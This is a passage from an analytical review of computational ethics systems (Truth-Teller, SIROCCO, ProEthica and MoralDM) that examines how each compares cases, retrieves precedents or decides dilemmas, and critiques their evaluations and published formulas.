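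The point about Victor's motive is questionable. Goodwill is one more reason for Victor to be honest, and it is hard to see why disclosure should become less justified because it may also help the business. The rule seems to measure how admirable a person's motives would be rather than how well the reasons support the act. The text also omits two reasons in the encoding: the unknown future harm that disclosure might spare Victor's client, and the distress of Sammie, the child who is about to leave the team, whom anyone advising Terry would surely mention.

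McLaren and Ashley also present Truth-Teller's comparison of Victor with Josh. A man whom Josh recognises from the newspaper as a murderer at large asks where Josh's neighbour Judy lives. The man has killed two of his three former wives, and Judy is the third. Truth-Teller assigns this pair to the context for differences in criticality. It starts with the danger to Judy's life and the distress her family would suffer, describes the dilemmas as difficult to compare, and lists Victor's reasons on both sides as far less critical. It does not assess who has the stronger basis for telling the truth.

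A casuist would probably learn more from comparing the two cases. Most people regard Josh's case as a paradigm of justified concealment, although Immanuel Kant held that one may not lie even to a murderer who asks where the victim is. Victor has no reason for concealment nearly as strong as Josh's. Truth-Teller's text contains the information needed to reach that conclusion, but the reader has to draw it.

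### How ethicists graded the comparisons

After an earlier trial with a single ethicist, McLaren and Ashley asked five ethicists to grade Truth-Teller's output. In the main part of the test, the graders read 20 comparisons the program had produced from randomly selected pairs of cases, mixed with two written by people, a graduate student in medical ethics and a law professor. The graders knew that some texts came from people and some from a program, but not which or how many. They were told to grade the texts like short answers by undergraduates and to disregard clumsy wording unless it affected the substance.

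Each text received three grades from 1 to 10. Reasonableness ran from wrong-headed to sophisticated, completeness from shallow to comprehensive, and context sensitivity from insensitive to perceptive. In a further test, the graders read five comparisons of Victor with different people, including Terry and Josh, and graded them as a set. These were the mean grades:

| Texts | Reasonableness | Completeness | Context sensitivity |
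|---|---|---|---|
| 20 by Truth-Teller, random pairs | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 2 by people | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| 5 by Truth-Teller, all involving Victor | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

The two human texts scored very differently. One had the highest mean of all 22 texts on every criterion, with 9.0, 8.8 and 8.8. Judging from the human averages, the other must have scored about 7.4, 6.6 and 6.8, and two of the program's texts beat it on all three. McLaren and Ashley found this encouraging and called the program "somewhat successful". They also acknowledged that two human texts were too few for a proper comparison, and that the people and the program had not written about the same pairs of cases. A writer might have scored well just because the pair was easy.

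The higher grades for the Victor set are harder to interpret. McLaren and Ashley attribute them partly to the format, since graders can more easily notice that a program adapts to context when one case stays the same and the other changes. That is plausible, but each grader gave only one grade per criterion for the whole set, and only the 20 pairs in the main test were selected randomly.

The graders were also not entirely independent of the project. McLaren and Ashley thank five people for taking part, including Strong, whose procedure they hoped to implement, and Matthew Keefer, who published a study with Ashley the following year. The graders did not know which texts the program had written, and this limits any favouritism, but sentences about what two people "abstractly share" may have identified some of the program's texts.

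A more serious problem is that the grades do not separate Truth-Teller's comparison from the encoder's work. A trivial program that printed the encoder's reasons for each case side by side would also have got credit for perceptive reasons, such as the client's right to know about inexperience. Without grades for such a program, nobody can tell how many of Truth-Teller's six points out of ten came from aligning, qualifying and selecting.

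In their written comments, the graders tended to question the program's abstract matches. One objected that it grouped professional status with financial gain under producing benefit. McLaren and Ashley suggest that the grader may have wanted a more specific category, such as selfish benefits from a job, or that people reflecting on dilemmas look for exact matches. The criticism affects much of the program's best-known example, the comparison of Victor with Terry, because all the shared reasons in it are abstract matches. It also resembles the old objection to casuistry that any two cases are alike in some way, since a program whose hierarchy has only four top categories will find similarities between many dilemmas.

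Several graders also complained that Truth-Teller did not consider hypotheticals. It treated the facts of each story as fixed, whereas an ethicist would want to know whether Victor could bring in an experienced colleague, or whether Sammie's family had lied about the child's age. McLaren and Ashley considered borrowing from HYPO to address this, but thought it would require a more elaborate representation of reasons, actions and people.

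### How students and more experienced reasoners use cases

McLaren and Ashley designed Truth-Teller around what philosophers had written about comparing cases. In *Ethical Reasoning Strategies and Their Relation to Case-Based Instruction*, Ashley and Keefer (1996) investigated whether people actually reason that way. They gave 12 dilemmas about disclosing information to 14 pupils at a leading suburban high school near Pittsburgh and to six graduate students in medical ethics. Nine dilemmas involved health care and three involved young people at work. Participants wrote what the person in each story should do and why.

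In one dilemma, a doctor believes that an elderly patient with high blood pressure needs more than three days in hospital to recover from her demanding family. Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, will pay for only three. The doctor must decide whether to report a more serious condition than the patient has. One graduate student answered no, because that would cheat everybody who pays for the system, and a difficult family was a matter for social services. Another started from the doctor's obligation to provide adequate care, and said the doctor should look for a free-care fund, a place in a nursing home or an accurate diagnosis that allowed a longer stay, and should report a false diagnosis only if all else failed.

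Ashley and Keefer classified the appeal to cheating as a principled strategy, in which a person decides by one general rule and disregards other considerations. They classified the answer about the doctor's obligations as a role-based strategy, in which a person works out what a particular role requires in the circumstances. The remaining strategy, common among the school pupils, was to justify an action by its consequences. For example, one pupil thought a hospital resident should tell a girl's parents about her plan to leave, because she might starve herself and the parents might sue.

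The graduate students used the role-based strategy in 68 per cent of their 63 answers. The pupils spread their 149 answers more evenly, with 30 per cent appealing to principles, 28 per cent to roles and 24 per cent to consequences. The graduate students also gave more complex answers. In the most complex kind, a participant either described conditions that would have made a different action right and showed that they did not hold, or explained why one of the available actions was wrong and proposed an alternative. Nearly 40 per cent of the graduate students' answers were both role-based and of this kind, compared with about 3 per cent of the pupils' answers.

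Ashley and Keefer call these results preliminary. They had not yet checked whether different raters would classify the answers the same way, and the 63 graduate answers came from only six people. Also, most of the dilemmas were set in health care, which medical ethics students know but school pupils mostly don't. Ashley and Keefer accept that applying the role-based strategy takes this knowledge, but they suspect it also takes practice in posing hypothetical conditions.

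Ashley and Keefer had expected the more experienced group to compare cases explicitly, as Strong recommends, and had chosen dilemmas among which participants could draw analogies. But even the graduate students rarely mentioned one case when discussing another. Ashley and Keefer argue that the role-based strategy is still closer to casuistry than the others are, because it treats a dilemma as an instance of a familiar pattern. But the patterns were much more general than individual cases.

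Truth-Teller therefore resembles neither the graduate students nor the pupils in its most distinctive operation, setting two cases side by side. It is closer to the graduate students in its attention to roles. Its hierarchy of relationships ranks a lawyer's duty to a client above a coach's duty to opposing players, and some of its cases include an alternative to the two obvious options. For example, when Rick learns that his father is having an affair and wonders whether to tell his mother, he could talk to his father first. But Truth-Teller lacks the hypothetical reasoning that most clearly distinguished the graduate students from the pupils. Separately, several of the ethicists who graded the program had noted the same gap.

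The study leaves open the possibility that people use cases. Ashley and Keefer asked participants to resolve dilemmas, whereas Truth-Teller compares them, and someone may recognise a familiar pattern without mentioning the cases that made it familiar. Ashley and Keefer could have tested the program more fairly as a psychological model by asking participants to compare the same pairs of cases as Truth-Teller and examining which similarities and differences they listed. They planned to adapt Truth-Teller to the strategies they had found.

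### Advising and deciding

The participants in that study had to give an answer for each dilemma, but Truth-Teller does not have to. Its comparison of Victor with Terry does not settle which of them has the stronger basis for honesty. Even if it did, neither would know what to do, because a reason for honesty can be stronger in Victor's case than in Terry's and still be weaker than Victor's reasons for silence. One can fairly object that Truth-Teller stops where moral deliberation gets difficult.

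In law, comparing a new case with an earlier one can support a conclusion because the earlier case has an outcome. If the plaintiff won the earlier case and every relevant difference makes the present plaintiff's position stronger, the present plaintiff should win too. Truth-Teller could support the same inference if its cases came with answers that ethicists agreed on. Even then, agreement that Terry should report Sammie's age would not settle what Victor should do. Victor's reasons for honesty are stronger than Terry's in one respect and weaker in several others, so someone would still have to decide how much each difference matters.

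In *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning*, McLaren (2006) discusses Truth-Teller in asking how machines might support people in ethical reasoning, or even replace them. McLaren argues that such programs should support human judgement and leave the decision to people. The version of the article in Anderson and Anderson's (2011) edited collection gives several reasons why ethics is hard to program: abstract principles are difficult to apply by formal deduction, philosophers disagree about the best ethical theory, and people's moral premises are varied, poorly understood and often bound up with religion.

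Some formal methods remain possible despite the difficulty with deduction. In *A formalisation of argumentation schemes for case-based reasoning in ASPIC+*, Prakken, Wyner and colleagues express arguments from legal cases as defeasible rules, which support a conclusion unless a counterargument defeats it. They start from the style of argument in CATO, a program related to HYPO that Vincent Aleven and Ashley built to teach first-year law students. So a program can derive conclusions from cases without treating principles as axioms, as long as somebody supplies the outcomes and the ways one argument can defeat another.

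Disagreement among philosophers is also less of an obstacle in a narrow field. MedEthEx, a program from the mid-2000s, handled one kind of dilemma, in which a competent patient has refused a recommended treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Its designers gave it cases with answers they believed ethicists agreed on, and it learned from them how to balance respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good. This result is consistent with McLaren's caution, because most moral questions involve more options and less agreement.

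McLaren's strongest reason is that people hold different moral premises, so a program that decides for everyone has to favour some premises over others. Truth-Teller also favours some premises, though on a smaller scale. Its rule of strength treats an altruistic reason as stronger than a selfish one, other things being equal, and ranks criticality ahead of principle. The points it selects to print then determine what the user thinks about. Someone who reads the comparison of Victor with Terry learns that Victor's motives are partly selfish but is not reminded that the client may come to harm. Such advice may affect the user's decision, even though the user is free to make it.

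If programs should support human judgement, as McLaren argued, Truth-Teller should help people reason better about their own dilemmas. Ethicists graded its comparisons as fairly reasonable, but the grading did not test whether they helped anyone. A test would give the comparisons to people facing a decision and check whether they noticed more of what mattered than people who had only the story. Teaching is the most natural setting for this, because a verdict from the program would spoil the exercise. Ashley and Keefer thought that practice in comparing cases could teach novices what to look for in a dilemma, and McLaren later planned an ethics tutor based on one of the Pittsburgh programs.

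The idea that computers should assist moral reasoning still has supporters. *Doing Ethics with AI*, by Ghose, Rasaee and colleagues including the philosophers Peter Singer and Julian Savulescu, calls it computer-aided ethics and proposes using computational systems as tools for evaluating what to do.

Truth-Teller leaves its user to choose which cases to compare, and the choice affects what the comparison brings out. Victor seems to have little excuse for silence when compared with Josh, but comparing him with Terry raises the question of what a professional owes a client that a coach does not owe an opposing team. The user may not know which comparison would be most helpful. *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* (McLaren, 2003) describes SIROCCO, a program that searches for relevant past cases itself.

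## Finding relevant principles and precedents in SIROCCO

SIROCCO (System for Intelligent Retrieval of Operationalized Cases and COdes) searches for ethical rules and past decisions that may be relevant to a new case in engineering ethics. McLaren and Ashley wanted it to help engineers and students analyse new cases (*Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO*, 1999).

SIROCCO's rules and decisions come from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) in the US. The society's president appoints seven licensed members to a Board of Ethical Review, which gives opinions on how the NSPE code of ethics applies to specific cases. The board dates from 1954 and has issued more than 650 opinions, by NSPE's count. Engineers can now search these online by subject, keyword, year and section of the code. But searching by section only helps someone who already knows which section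 applies, and a keyword search can miss a similar case described in other words. SIROCCO starts from the facts of the new case.

### How decisions give a principle its meaning

The code begins with short, general duties. In the list that accompanies NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases*, engineers must put the safety, health and welfare of the public first, work only in areas of their competence, and make public statements only objectively and truthfully. To apply the duty of competence by deduction, a program would need a definition of competence precise enough to check against the facts. One of the code's more detailed provisions requires engineers to be qualified by education or experience in the technical field involved, but someone still has to decide how much experience is enough and where one field ends and another begins.

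The board's Case 24-2, on the use of artificial intelligence, raises this kind of question. In the facts published by NSPE, Engineer A enters a client's information into AI software to get a first draft of a report. Because the engineer does not know the software well, the engineer checks key facts against journal articles and searches the web for copied wording, then sends the draft to the client without mentioning the software. Whether Engineer A worked outside an area of competence depends on whether competence covers only the subject of the report or also the tool that drafted it, and the wording of the duty does not settle this.

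In *Assessing Relevance with Extensionally Defined Principles and Cases*, McLaren and Ashley (2000) studied hundreds of opinions in professional ethics and proposed that decision makers define such principles extensionally. An extensional definition lists the things that fall under a term, whereas an intensional definition states a condition, as when a geometry book defines a triangle as a closed figure with three straight sides. On this hypothesis, the board's opinions build up a list of situations in which engineers stayed within their competence or went beyond it, and the board has no separate formula for competence.

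Every case contains many facts, and only some of them mattered to the decision, so a bare list would not help much. McLaren and Ashley therefore wanted SIROCCO to use operationalizations, the ways a decision maker ties an abstract principle to the specific facts of a case. Suppose a decision maker criticises an engineer who signed drawings for a building's foundations without ever having designed foundations. The opinion may also mention the fee and the client's impatience, but the decision maker ties the duty of competence to the signature and the lack of experience. If someone records that link, a program can use it to give those two facts more weight than the fee when it looks for similar cases.

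An old objection to casuistry concerns which similarities between cases should count. Truth-Teller's designers had to decide this themselves, but for SIROCCO they could take much of the judgement from the board, which partly answers the objection.

Past decisions still do not determine how a principle applies to the next case. The opinion about the foundations fits a rule that engineers must understand the subject of their work, but it also fits a stricter rule that they must understand their tools as well. These rules may lead to different verdicts on Engineer A. Another opinion could rule out one of them, but other rules that fit all the decisions so far would still lead to different verdicts in some future case. So anyone using an extensional definition must also judge which past cases the new one resembles, and whether it is similar enough to justify the same verdict. SIROCCO helps its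 user judge the resemblance but leaves the verdict to the user.

### Searching in two stages

Comparing a new case in detail with every past case is slow, so SIROCCO first quickly selects past cases that share facts with the new one. It then compares the best candidates with the new case more closely, using structure mapping, which aligns two situations by their shared relations more than by their surface features. MAC/FAC, a model of how people are reminded of past situations, has a similar two-stage process.

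An invented example shows why the slower comparison is worthwhile. An engineer finds a crack in a bridge and reports it to the client, who asks the engineer to keep quiet. In one past case, the client found a crack and reported it, and the engineer asked for silence. The two cases have the same elements, so a simple count would rate them as very similar. Aligning their relations would show that the engineer in the new case corresponds to the client in the old one, and a professional's duties do not transfer to a client. A more useful precedent would be a case about a leak at a chemical plant that shares fewer details but in which an engineer discovers a danger, reports it and is pressured to stay silent.

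The case about the leak can help only if it gets through the first stage, and a quick selection by shared facts may discard it. McLaren and Ashley tested this stage separately in their 1999 paper, including its sensitivity to small variations in the description of a case. Two people who encode the same story will probably produce different chronologies, even with the fixed vocabulary of SIROCCO's Ethics Transcription Language, and ideally the program would suggest the same precedents to both. But it shouldn't ignore all small variations, since a small change in timing can decide a case. McLaren and Ashley also built a web tool for entering cases, partly to make the encodings more consistent.

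Another difficulty is that some past case will always be the most similar to a new one, even when none is similar enough to be useful. McLaren and Ashley (2001), in *Helping a CBR Program Know What It Knows*, concluded that SIROCCO should sometimes report that it lacks the knowledge to suggest provisions or cases. They added three metarules, or rules for judging the program's own results, each drawing on deeper knowledge of how its matching works. In their experiments, the metarules could improve the program's advice overall.

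How much such rules appear to help depends on how a test scores cases where the program makes no suggestions. If there is no penalty, a program can raise its average by answering only the easy cases. An engineer who gets no suggestions goes without help but knows to look elsewhere, while one who gets an irrelevant precedent may rely on it.

### What agreement with the board shows

The main test of SIROCCO compared its suggestions with the board's own citations. In their 2000 paper, McLaren and Ashley report that information about operationalizations allowed SIROCCO to predict relevant principles and past cases more accurately than competing approaches that did not use it. When ethicists graded Truth-Teller, they may have given the program credit for perceptive reasons that the encoder had written. The SIROCCO test avoids this weakness because it compared the program's output with opinions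 that the board had written for its own purposes.

The competing approaches did worse partly because they had less information, so the result is better evidence for the value of the extra information than for SIROCCO's particular algorithm. The result also suggests that the board applies its code with some consistency. If the board had linked its principles to facts haphazardly, the links in old opinions would not have helped to predict its citations in new ones.

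Predicting citations is a narrower task than predicting verdicts. The board could cite the duty of competence both when it criticises an engineer and when it clears one, and a program that retrieved the provision would be right both times. The board may also find a precedent relevant because it differs from the new case, and cite it to explain why it reached a different conclusion.

The citations are also an imperfect standard of relevance. Board members may overlook a useful precedent among hundreds of opinions, or leave one out because two others make the same point. A program that suggested the missing precedent would score lower even though the suggestion was good. Conversely, NSPE warns that opinions issued before 1980 may no longer be valid because the code and the law have changed. This complicates the idea that past cases define a principle, since the principle can change while the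 list of cases keeps growing. A program that relies on the list needs some way to remove outdated cases.

Even perfect agreement with the board would not show that SIROCCO's suggestions were morally sound. The board interprets one profession's code, and its members all belong to the society that issued the code. Some critics have argued that the board's opinions on trade unions favour industry over the interests of engineers as employees. A program that learned which precedents the board cites in such cases would reproduce any bias in the board's selection. Agreement also would not show that SIROCCO finds precedents the way board members do. Members may remember a precedent because they helped to write it, or find one by looking up a section of the code.

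Agreement with the board is still valuable for McLaren and Ashley's purpose. An engineer who wants to know how the profession would regard some conduct needs to find the principles and precedents the board would consult, whether or not they are right.

### Language models and the same board

SIROCCO depends on people to encode every case and to record how the board tied its principles to the facts. Christopher Rauch and Rosina Weber of Drexel University now use large language models for much of this work. *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis* (Rauch, 2025) introduced their system, ProEthica, which applies language models to NSPE's code and the board's opinions. Like SIROCCO, it is an aid to human judgement. Rauch designed its retrieval of precedents partly to counter the tendency of language models to invent content. SIROCCO could suggest irrelevant precedents,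 but it couldn't invent them because it only chose among stored cases.

*ProEthica* (Rauch and Weber, 2026) builds on McLaren's idea of defining principles through the board's decisions. The system describes a case by nine kinds of component: roles, principles, obligations, states, resources, actions, events, capabilities and constraints. The components depend on one another. A professional role generates abstract principles, which specify concrete obligations. States describe the situation, and resources describe the knowledge available in it. Events prompt actions, while capabilities and constraints limit what the professional can or may do. An ontology, a formal set of concepts and their definitions, restricts the language model to components that fit those definitions.

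Rauch and Weber demonstrate the system on Case 24-2, the one about Engineer A. The language model works through the text in three passes:

| Pass | What the language model extracts | What the user changes or approves |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 4 roles, 16 states, 29 resources | Edits 2 definitions, approves 1 new class |
| Norms | 18 principles, 18 obligations, 18 constraints, 20 capabilities | Modifies 3 definitions, approves 2 new classes |
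| Time | 3 events and 7 actions, with 12 temporal relations and 6 causal chains | Adjusts 1 causal chain |

ProEthica uses these components to identify two tensions between principles, including one between efficiency and competence. It also identifies two conflicts between obligations, including one between delivering on time and validating the work. It lists five alternatives that Engineer A did not pursue, such as hiring a specialist or declining the project. It then presents the case as an interactive timeline with decision points and compares it with 23 similar precedents.

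The user in this demonstration corrected little, which suggests that the process takes much less labour than hand encoding. The encoding may still be inaccurate, since a reviewer faced with more than 130 components may not examine each one closely. Short labels can also hide important distinctions. One extracted action is "Uses AI without verification", but Engineer A checked the report thoroughly. The label presumably refers to design work in the same case, and a search that matched only the label could miss the difference between the two uses of AI.

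In *Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction*, Rauch and Weber (2027) give ProEthica a test much like SIROCCO's, measuring how well it recovered the precedents that the board had cited across 119 cases. The system converts each component into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It compares each kind of component separately, so a user can see whether two cases have similar roles, principles or actions. The structured methods recovered cited precedents at three to eight times the rate expected by chance, and did better than embeddings of whole sections of text.

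The usefulness of such a list depends on its length. A program that picks ten of the other 118 cases at random has about an 8.5 per cent chance of including any particular cited precedent. Three to eight times that rate would be roughly 25 to 68 per cent. If the program picks only one case, the same multiples give about 2.5 to 7 per cent. An engineer with a list of ten could reasonably expect some help at the upper rate, but would still have to search for the precedents it missed.

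A retrieval test best predicts performance on new problems if the description of each test case leaves out everything the board added, because an engineer with a new problem has only the facts. A published opinion also contains the board's analysis and conclusions, and the resources that ProEthica extracted from Case 24-2 include a provision of the code. The board is likely to cite one opinion in another that discusses the same provisions, so including the provisions makes related cases easier to find. SIROCCO faced the harder task because it had to suggest the provisions itself.

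SIROCCO's second stage aligns the relations between facts, so it can detect when two people have swapped roles. ProEthica extracts some relations, such as the order of events, but it scores cases for retrieval by comparing their components. Embeddings are better at matching components that mean the same thing in different words, while structure mapping is better at showing who did what to whom. A combined system could use embeddings to select candidates and then align their relations, much as SIROCCO's two stages do.

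The two retrieval tests used different sets of cases and different competing methods, so their results are not directly comparable. In both, however, describing the ethically relevant parts of a case led to better retrieval than methods without that description. This supports McLaren's approach, although ProEthica's nine components are broader than operationalizations and do not directly test his account of them.

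*A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation* (Rauch, 2026) also reports a user study, in which evaluators with engineering training judged each of ProEthica's five ways of presenting an analysis helpful. That is encouraging for a tool meant to support deliberation, but people can find a presentation helpful without reaching better conclusions or noticing anything they would otherwise have missed.

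Other recent work gives language models related tasks. *Canary in the Mine* (2025) uses one to survey disciplinary complaints to Quebec's professional order of engineers. *Are LLMs complicated ethical dilemma analyzers?* (2025) collects 51 dilemmas from scientific research, each with a short expert opinion that proposes a resolution, and has several language models write their own answers from the descriptions. It also collects 145 other cases from the Online Ethics Center for Engineering and Science, covering engineering ethics among other subjects.

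Writing a resolution is more ambitious than finding precedents, and harder to score. A model's resolution may be sensible even if the expert did not think of it, or it may match the expert's conclusion for a bad reason. If the published opinion was in the training data, the model may also have memorized the answer. A list of precedents is easier to check because the engineer can read each case and decide whether it resembles the current problem.

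## Sacred values as rules and coarse comparisons in MoralDM

SIROCCO leaves the verdict to an engineer, but MoralDM picks one of the options in a dilemma. It either applies general rules about sacred values or copies the decision from a similar dilemma it has already solved. Until it has solved some dilemmas, it has to use the rules. The rules depend mainly on whether a sacred value is at stake and how much the outcomes differ. MoralDM measures that difference with deliberately crude arithmetic.

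### Counting outcomes and comparing them

MoralDM calculates the utility of an option by subtracting the number of people, species or square miles that would suffer a bad event from the number that would escape one. A short list in the knowledge base specifies the bad events, including dying, extinction, deforestation and layoffs. Every unit counts as one, so the program cannot weigh a life against a job. The convoy, dam and logging problems do not require such comparisons, because they trade lives for lives, fish for fish and forest for forest. The program also cannot handle what Tetlock calls a taboo trade-off, such as an offer of money for a child.

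MoralDM then compares the totals using order-of-magnitude reasoning, whereas an ordinary cost-benefit program would choose the option with the higher total. Order-of-magnitude reasoning is a branch of AI that deals with rough differences between quantities, and engineers had used it for tasks such as modelling chemical processes. Olivier Raiman, who developed an early version, compared it to weighing things on a coarse balance, which stays level unless one side is much heavier.

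Dehghani and colleagues simplified a system by Philippe Dague that has two adjustable settings and four relations between numbers. They kept one setting, *k*, which can range from 0 to 1, and three relations. Two of these matter for the decision:

- A and B are close if |A − B| ≤ k · max(|A|, |B|).
- A and B are distant if |A − B| > k · max(|A|, |B|).

The vertical bars drop any minus sign, so max(|A|, |B|) is the larger of the two sizes. If k is 0.2, then 90 and 100 are close, because they differ by 10 and a fifth of 100 is 20. At that setting 50 and 100 are distant, but they become close if k rises to 0.6. A higher k therefore makes the comparison coarser. Every pair of numbers satisfies exactly one of these two definitions, so they leave no cases for the remaining relation, "greater than", which is meant to fall between them.

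MoralDM sets k separately for each dilemma. It starts from the two quantities, a and b, with k = 1 − |a/b|. It then adjusts k by an amount ε, which also depends on k:

- ε = k/(1 − k) if k is less than ½.
- ε = (1 − k)/k if k is ½ or more.

If the dilemma involves a sacred value, the program adds ε to k, which makes the program less sensitive to the numbers. Otherwise it subtracts ε. The causal structure of the story can also raise or lower k by ε.

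### Three decision methods

Dehghani and colleagues describe three methods for turning this comparison into a decision:

| Method | When it applies | What it selects |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | No sacred value is at stake | The option with the highest utility |
| Utilitarian-deontological | A sacred value is at stake and the utilities are distant | The option with the highest utility |
| Pure deontological | A sacred value is at stake and the utilities are not distant | The option that does not violate a sacred value |

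Only the pure deontological method can choose an option with a worse total, so MoralDM's rules differ from a simple count only when a sacred value is at stake and the outcomes look close. This is psychologically attractive because someone who holds life sacred might treat 100 deaths and 1,000 deaths as similarly terrible and refuse to cause the 100 to prevent the 1,000, but agree to cause them if the difference were vast.

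### Checking the convoy

In their worked example, Dehghani and colleagues assign a utility of 900 to ordering the convoy to change course, for 1,000 people saved minus 100 dead. They assign −900 to inaction, which credits it with saving the 100 people in the first camp. They report that k starts at 0 and that ε is 1. Because life is a sacred value in the example, k rises to 1, and they conclude that 900 and −900 are close. The pure deontological method then leaves the trucks on course. They write that without the sacred value, k would have stayed at 0 and the utilities would have been distant. Dehghani's dissertation repeats the example with the same figures.

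The printed formulas do not give these results. The starting value of k is right, since 1 − |900/−900| is 0. But ε is then 0/(1 − 0), which is 0, not 1, so the sacred value leaves k unchanged. Even if k rose to 1, the utilities would not be close, because they differ by 1,800 and k times the larger absolute value is 900. MoralDM should therefore class them as distant, apply the utilitarian-deontological method and send the convoy to the second camp.

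The same problem affects other dilemmas. A positive and a negative number differ by the sum of their sizes, which is more than the larger size alone, so no k between 0 and 1 can make them close. Whenever acting has a positive total and inaction a negative one, the formula favours acting, with or without a sacred value. In the traffic-safety dilemma, for example, Dehghani and colleagues report utilities of 150 and −150 as "almost equal", but the formula makes them distant.

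The example still fails without the minus signs. Both utilities are then 900, so they are close at every k, including 0. This matches the reported result with a sacred value, but without one the utilities should be distant.

The program's rules, some of which Dehghani prints in an appendix, suggest a better repair. These rules compare the harm and the benefit within a single option, so for the order to the convoy they compare −100 with 1,000. Now k starts at 0.9 and ε is about 0.11. A sacred value raises k to 1.01, slightly above its permitted maximum, and the absence of one lowers it to 0.79. If the program drops the minus sign, both reported results follow:

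| Numbers compared | With a sacred value | Without a sacred value |
|---|---|---|
| Reported result | Close | Distant |
| 900 and −900, with k as reported | Distant (1,800 > 900) | Distant (1,800 > 0) |
| 900 and 900, with k as reported | Close (0 ≤ 900) | Close (0 ≤ 0) |
| −100 and 1,000 | Distant (1,100 > 1,011) | Distant (1,100 > 789) |
| 100 and 1,000 | Close (900 ≤ 1,011) | Distant (900 > 789) |

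The program probably did something like the calculation in the last row, and the worked example misdescribes it. This calculation is a reconstruction because the appendix leaves out some of the rules.

### How much the numbers matter

Awkwardly, this reconstruction makes the sizes of the numbers irrelevant to whether they count as close or distant. Suppose an option harms *s* people and saves a larger number, *l*. Since k starts at 1 − s/l, k times the larger number is l − s, the difference between the two. Every pair of numbers therefore starts on the border between close and distant. Dehghani and colleagues intended this, and describe the starting point as lying right between the two relations. A sacred value then makes the numbers close, and without one they are distant. If redirecting the convoy would kill one person and save a million, a sacred value would still make the numbers close,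 and MoralDM would choose not to redirect it.

So the result of the comparison depends on whether a sacred value is involved, not on the sizes of the groups. The utilitarian-deontological method, meant for cases in which the numbers overwhelm a sacred value, would never apply. Causal structure can lower k again, but only by the ε that the sacred value added. That returns the pair to the border, which the formula counts as close.

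This effect is much stronger than the one Ritov and Baron found, since people with low thresholds may still act when the harm is small enough. A program that never acts, however small the harm, represents only the most extreme of these people.

Giving each simulated person a fixed k would have preserved differences of degree, and the psychologists had already measured something equivalent. Someone who would redirect the convoy as long as no more than 300 people in the first camp died scores 0.3 on Ritov and Baron's index. k should be one minus the index, or 0.7 for that person. With 100 deaths against 1,000, the difference of 900 exceeds 700, so the numbers are distant and the program would send the trucks. With 400 deaths, the difference is only 600, so the program would not send them. The designers could then have tested MoralDM against individual participants' thresholds, a more demanding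 test than matching the majority's yes-or-no answer.

### Which way causal structure moves k

Waldmann and Dieterich's participants were more willing to sacrifice a few people for many when the rescuer moved the threat (agent intervention) than when the rescuer moved a victim (patient intervention). In MoralDM's terms, they were more sensitive to numbers in the first case, so agent intervention should lower k and patient intervention should raise it. The published descriptions of MoralDM disagree about this, and also about indirect causation:

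| Description of MoralDM | Agent intervention makes the program | Indirect causation makes the program |
|---|---|---|
| *An Integrated Reasoning Approach* (2008) | Less sensitive to numbers | More sensitive |
| *Order of Magnitude Reasoning* (2008) | Less sensitive | Less sensitive |
| *MoralDM* (2008) | Less sensitive | Less sensitive |
| Dehghani's dissertation (2009) | More sensitive | Less sensitive |

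Only the dissertation moves k in the direction that Waldmann and Dieterich's results support for agent intervention, but its literature review reverses their finding, as do two of the three papers. The third, *An Integrated Reasoning Approach*, reports the finding correctly but describes a program that does the opposite. The dissertation also reports that people are less sensitive to numbers when they cause harm directly, but its procedure makes the program more sensitive in that case.

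Some of these contradictions may be slips in writing, since "low sensitivity" and "low insensitivity" are easy to confuse. But anyone rebuilding MoralDM from the publications would have to guess which version its designers ran. The guess would not affect the convoy problem, because Dehghani and colleagues class both options (oddly, even inaction) as agent intervention with indirect causation and let the sacred value alone determine k. It would affect the restaurant problem, because throwing the bomb and throwing the guest each kill one person and save nine, so a program can distinguish them only by their causal structure.

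### A rule that selects inaction

In the papers, the pure deontological method selects the option that does not violate a sacred value. The rule that Dehghani prints works differently:

```
(<== (pureDeontologicalChoice ?choice)
     (choices ?decision ?choice)
     (involvesSacredValue ?choice)
     (notOrdersOfMagnitudeDifferent ?decision)
     (isInaction ?choice))
```

The arrow means "is true if", and words that start with a question mark are placeholders. So the program makes a pure deontological choice if the option belongs to the decision, the option involves a sacred value, the outcomes are not an order of magnitude apart, and the option is inaction. The rule requires the selected option to involve a sacred value, not to spare one. Inaction meets this condition in the convoy dilemma because 1,000 people die.

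The order to the convoy involves the same sacred value because it kills 100 people. In a similar dilemma, financial support could move from a factory with 50 workers to one with 500. Dehghani's printed solution marks both options as involving a sacred value. Only the last line of the rule distinguishes the two options, and it directly selects inaction.

The program needs that line because of how it stores sacred values. Dehghani listed them by hand as pairs of a thing and an event, such as people and dying, fish and extinction, forests and deforestation, or factory workers and layoffs. A death matches the entry for people however it comes about. Baron and Spranca's protected values concern what a person may do. A rule against causing someone's death would be closer to their idea, but the program would then have to distinguish causing a death from failing to prevent one. The encoding of the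 convoy does not make that distinction, because it represents the 1,000 deaths as a consequence of choosing inaction.

MoralDM therefore assumes omission bias rather than explaining it. An explanation would derive the preference for inaction from something else, such as the narrowing of attention that Waldmann and Dieterich propose, or the distinction between direct and indirect causation, to which Ritov and Baron later attributed most of the bias.

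If Dehghani deleted the entry for people and dying, MoralDM would send the convoy to the second camp. The rule therefore predicts that people who do not hold life sacred will choose to save more people, which agrees with the correlation Ritov and Baron found between protected values and omission bias. But the rule also implies that, when outcomes are close, a sacred value can never be a reason to act. Tanner and Medin's finding that protected values can favour action contradicts this.

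The printed rules also seem to give no answer to the restaurant problem when the options are to throw the bomb or the guest. Neither option is inaction, so the pure deontological rule fails. The utilitarian method does not apply, because life is sacred. On the reconstruction above, the utilitarian-deontological method does not apply either, because the numbers remain close. Dehghani and colleagues report that the rules produced the correct choice in this dilemma, so the working program may have contained a rule that is missing from the appendix.

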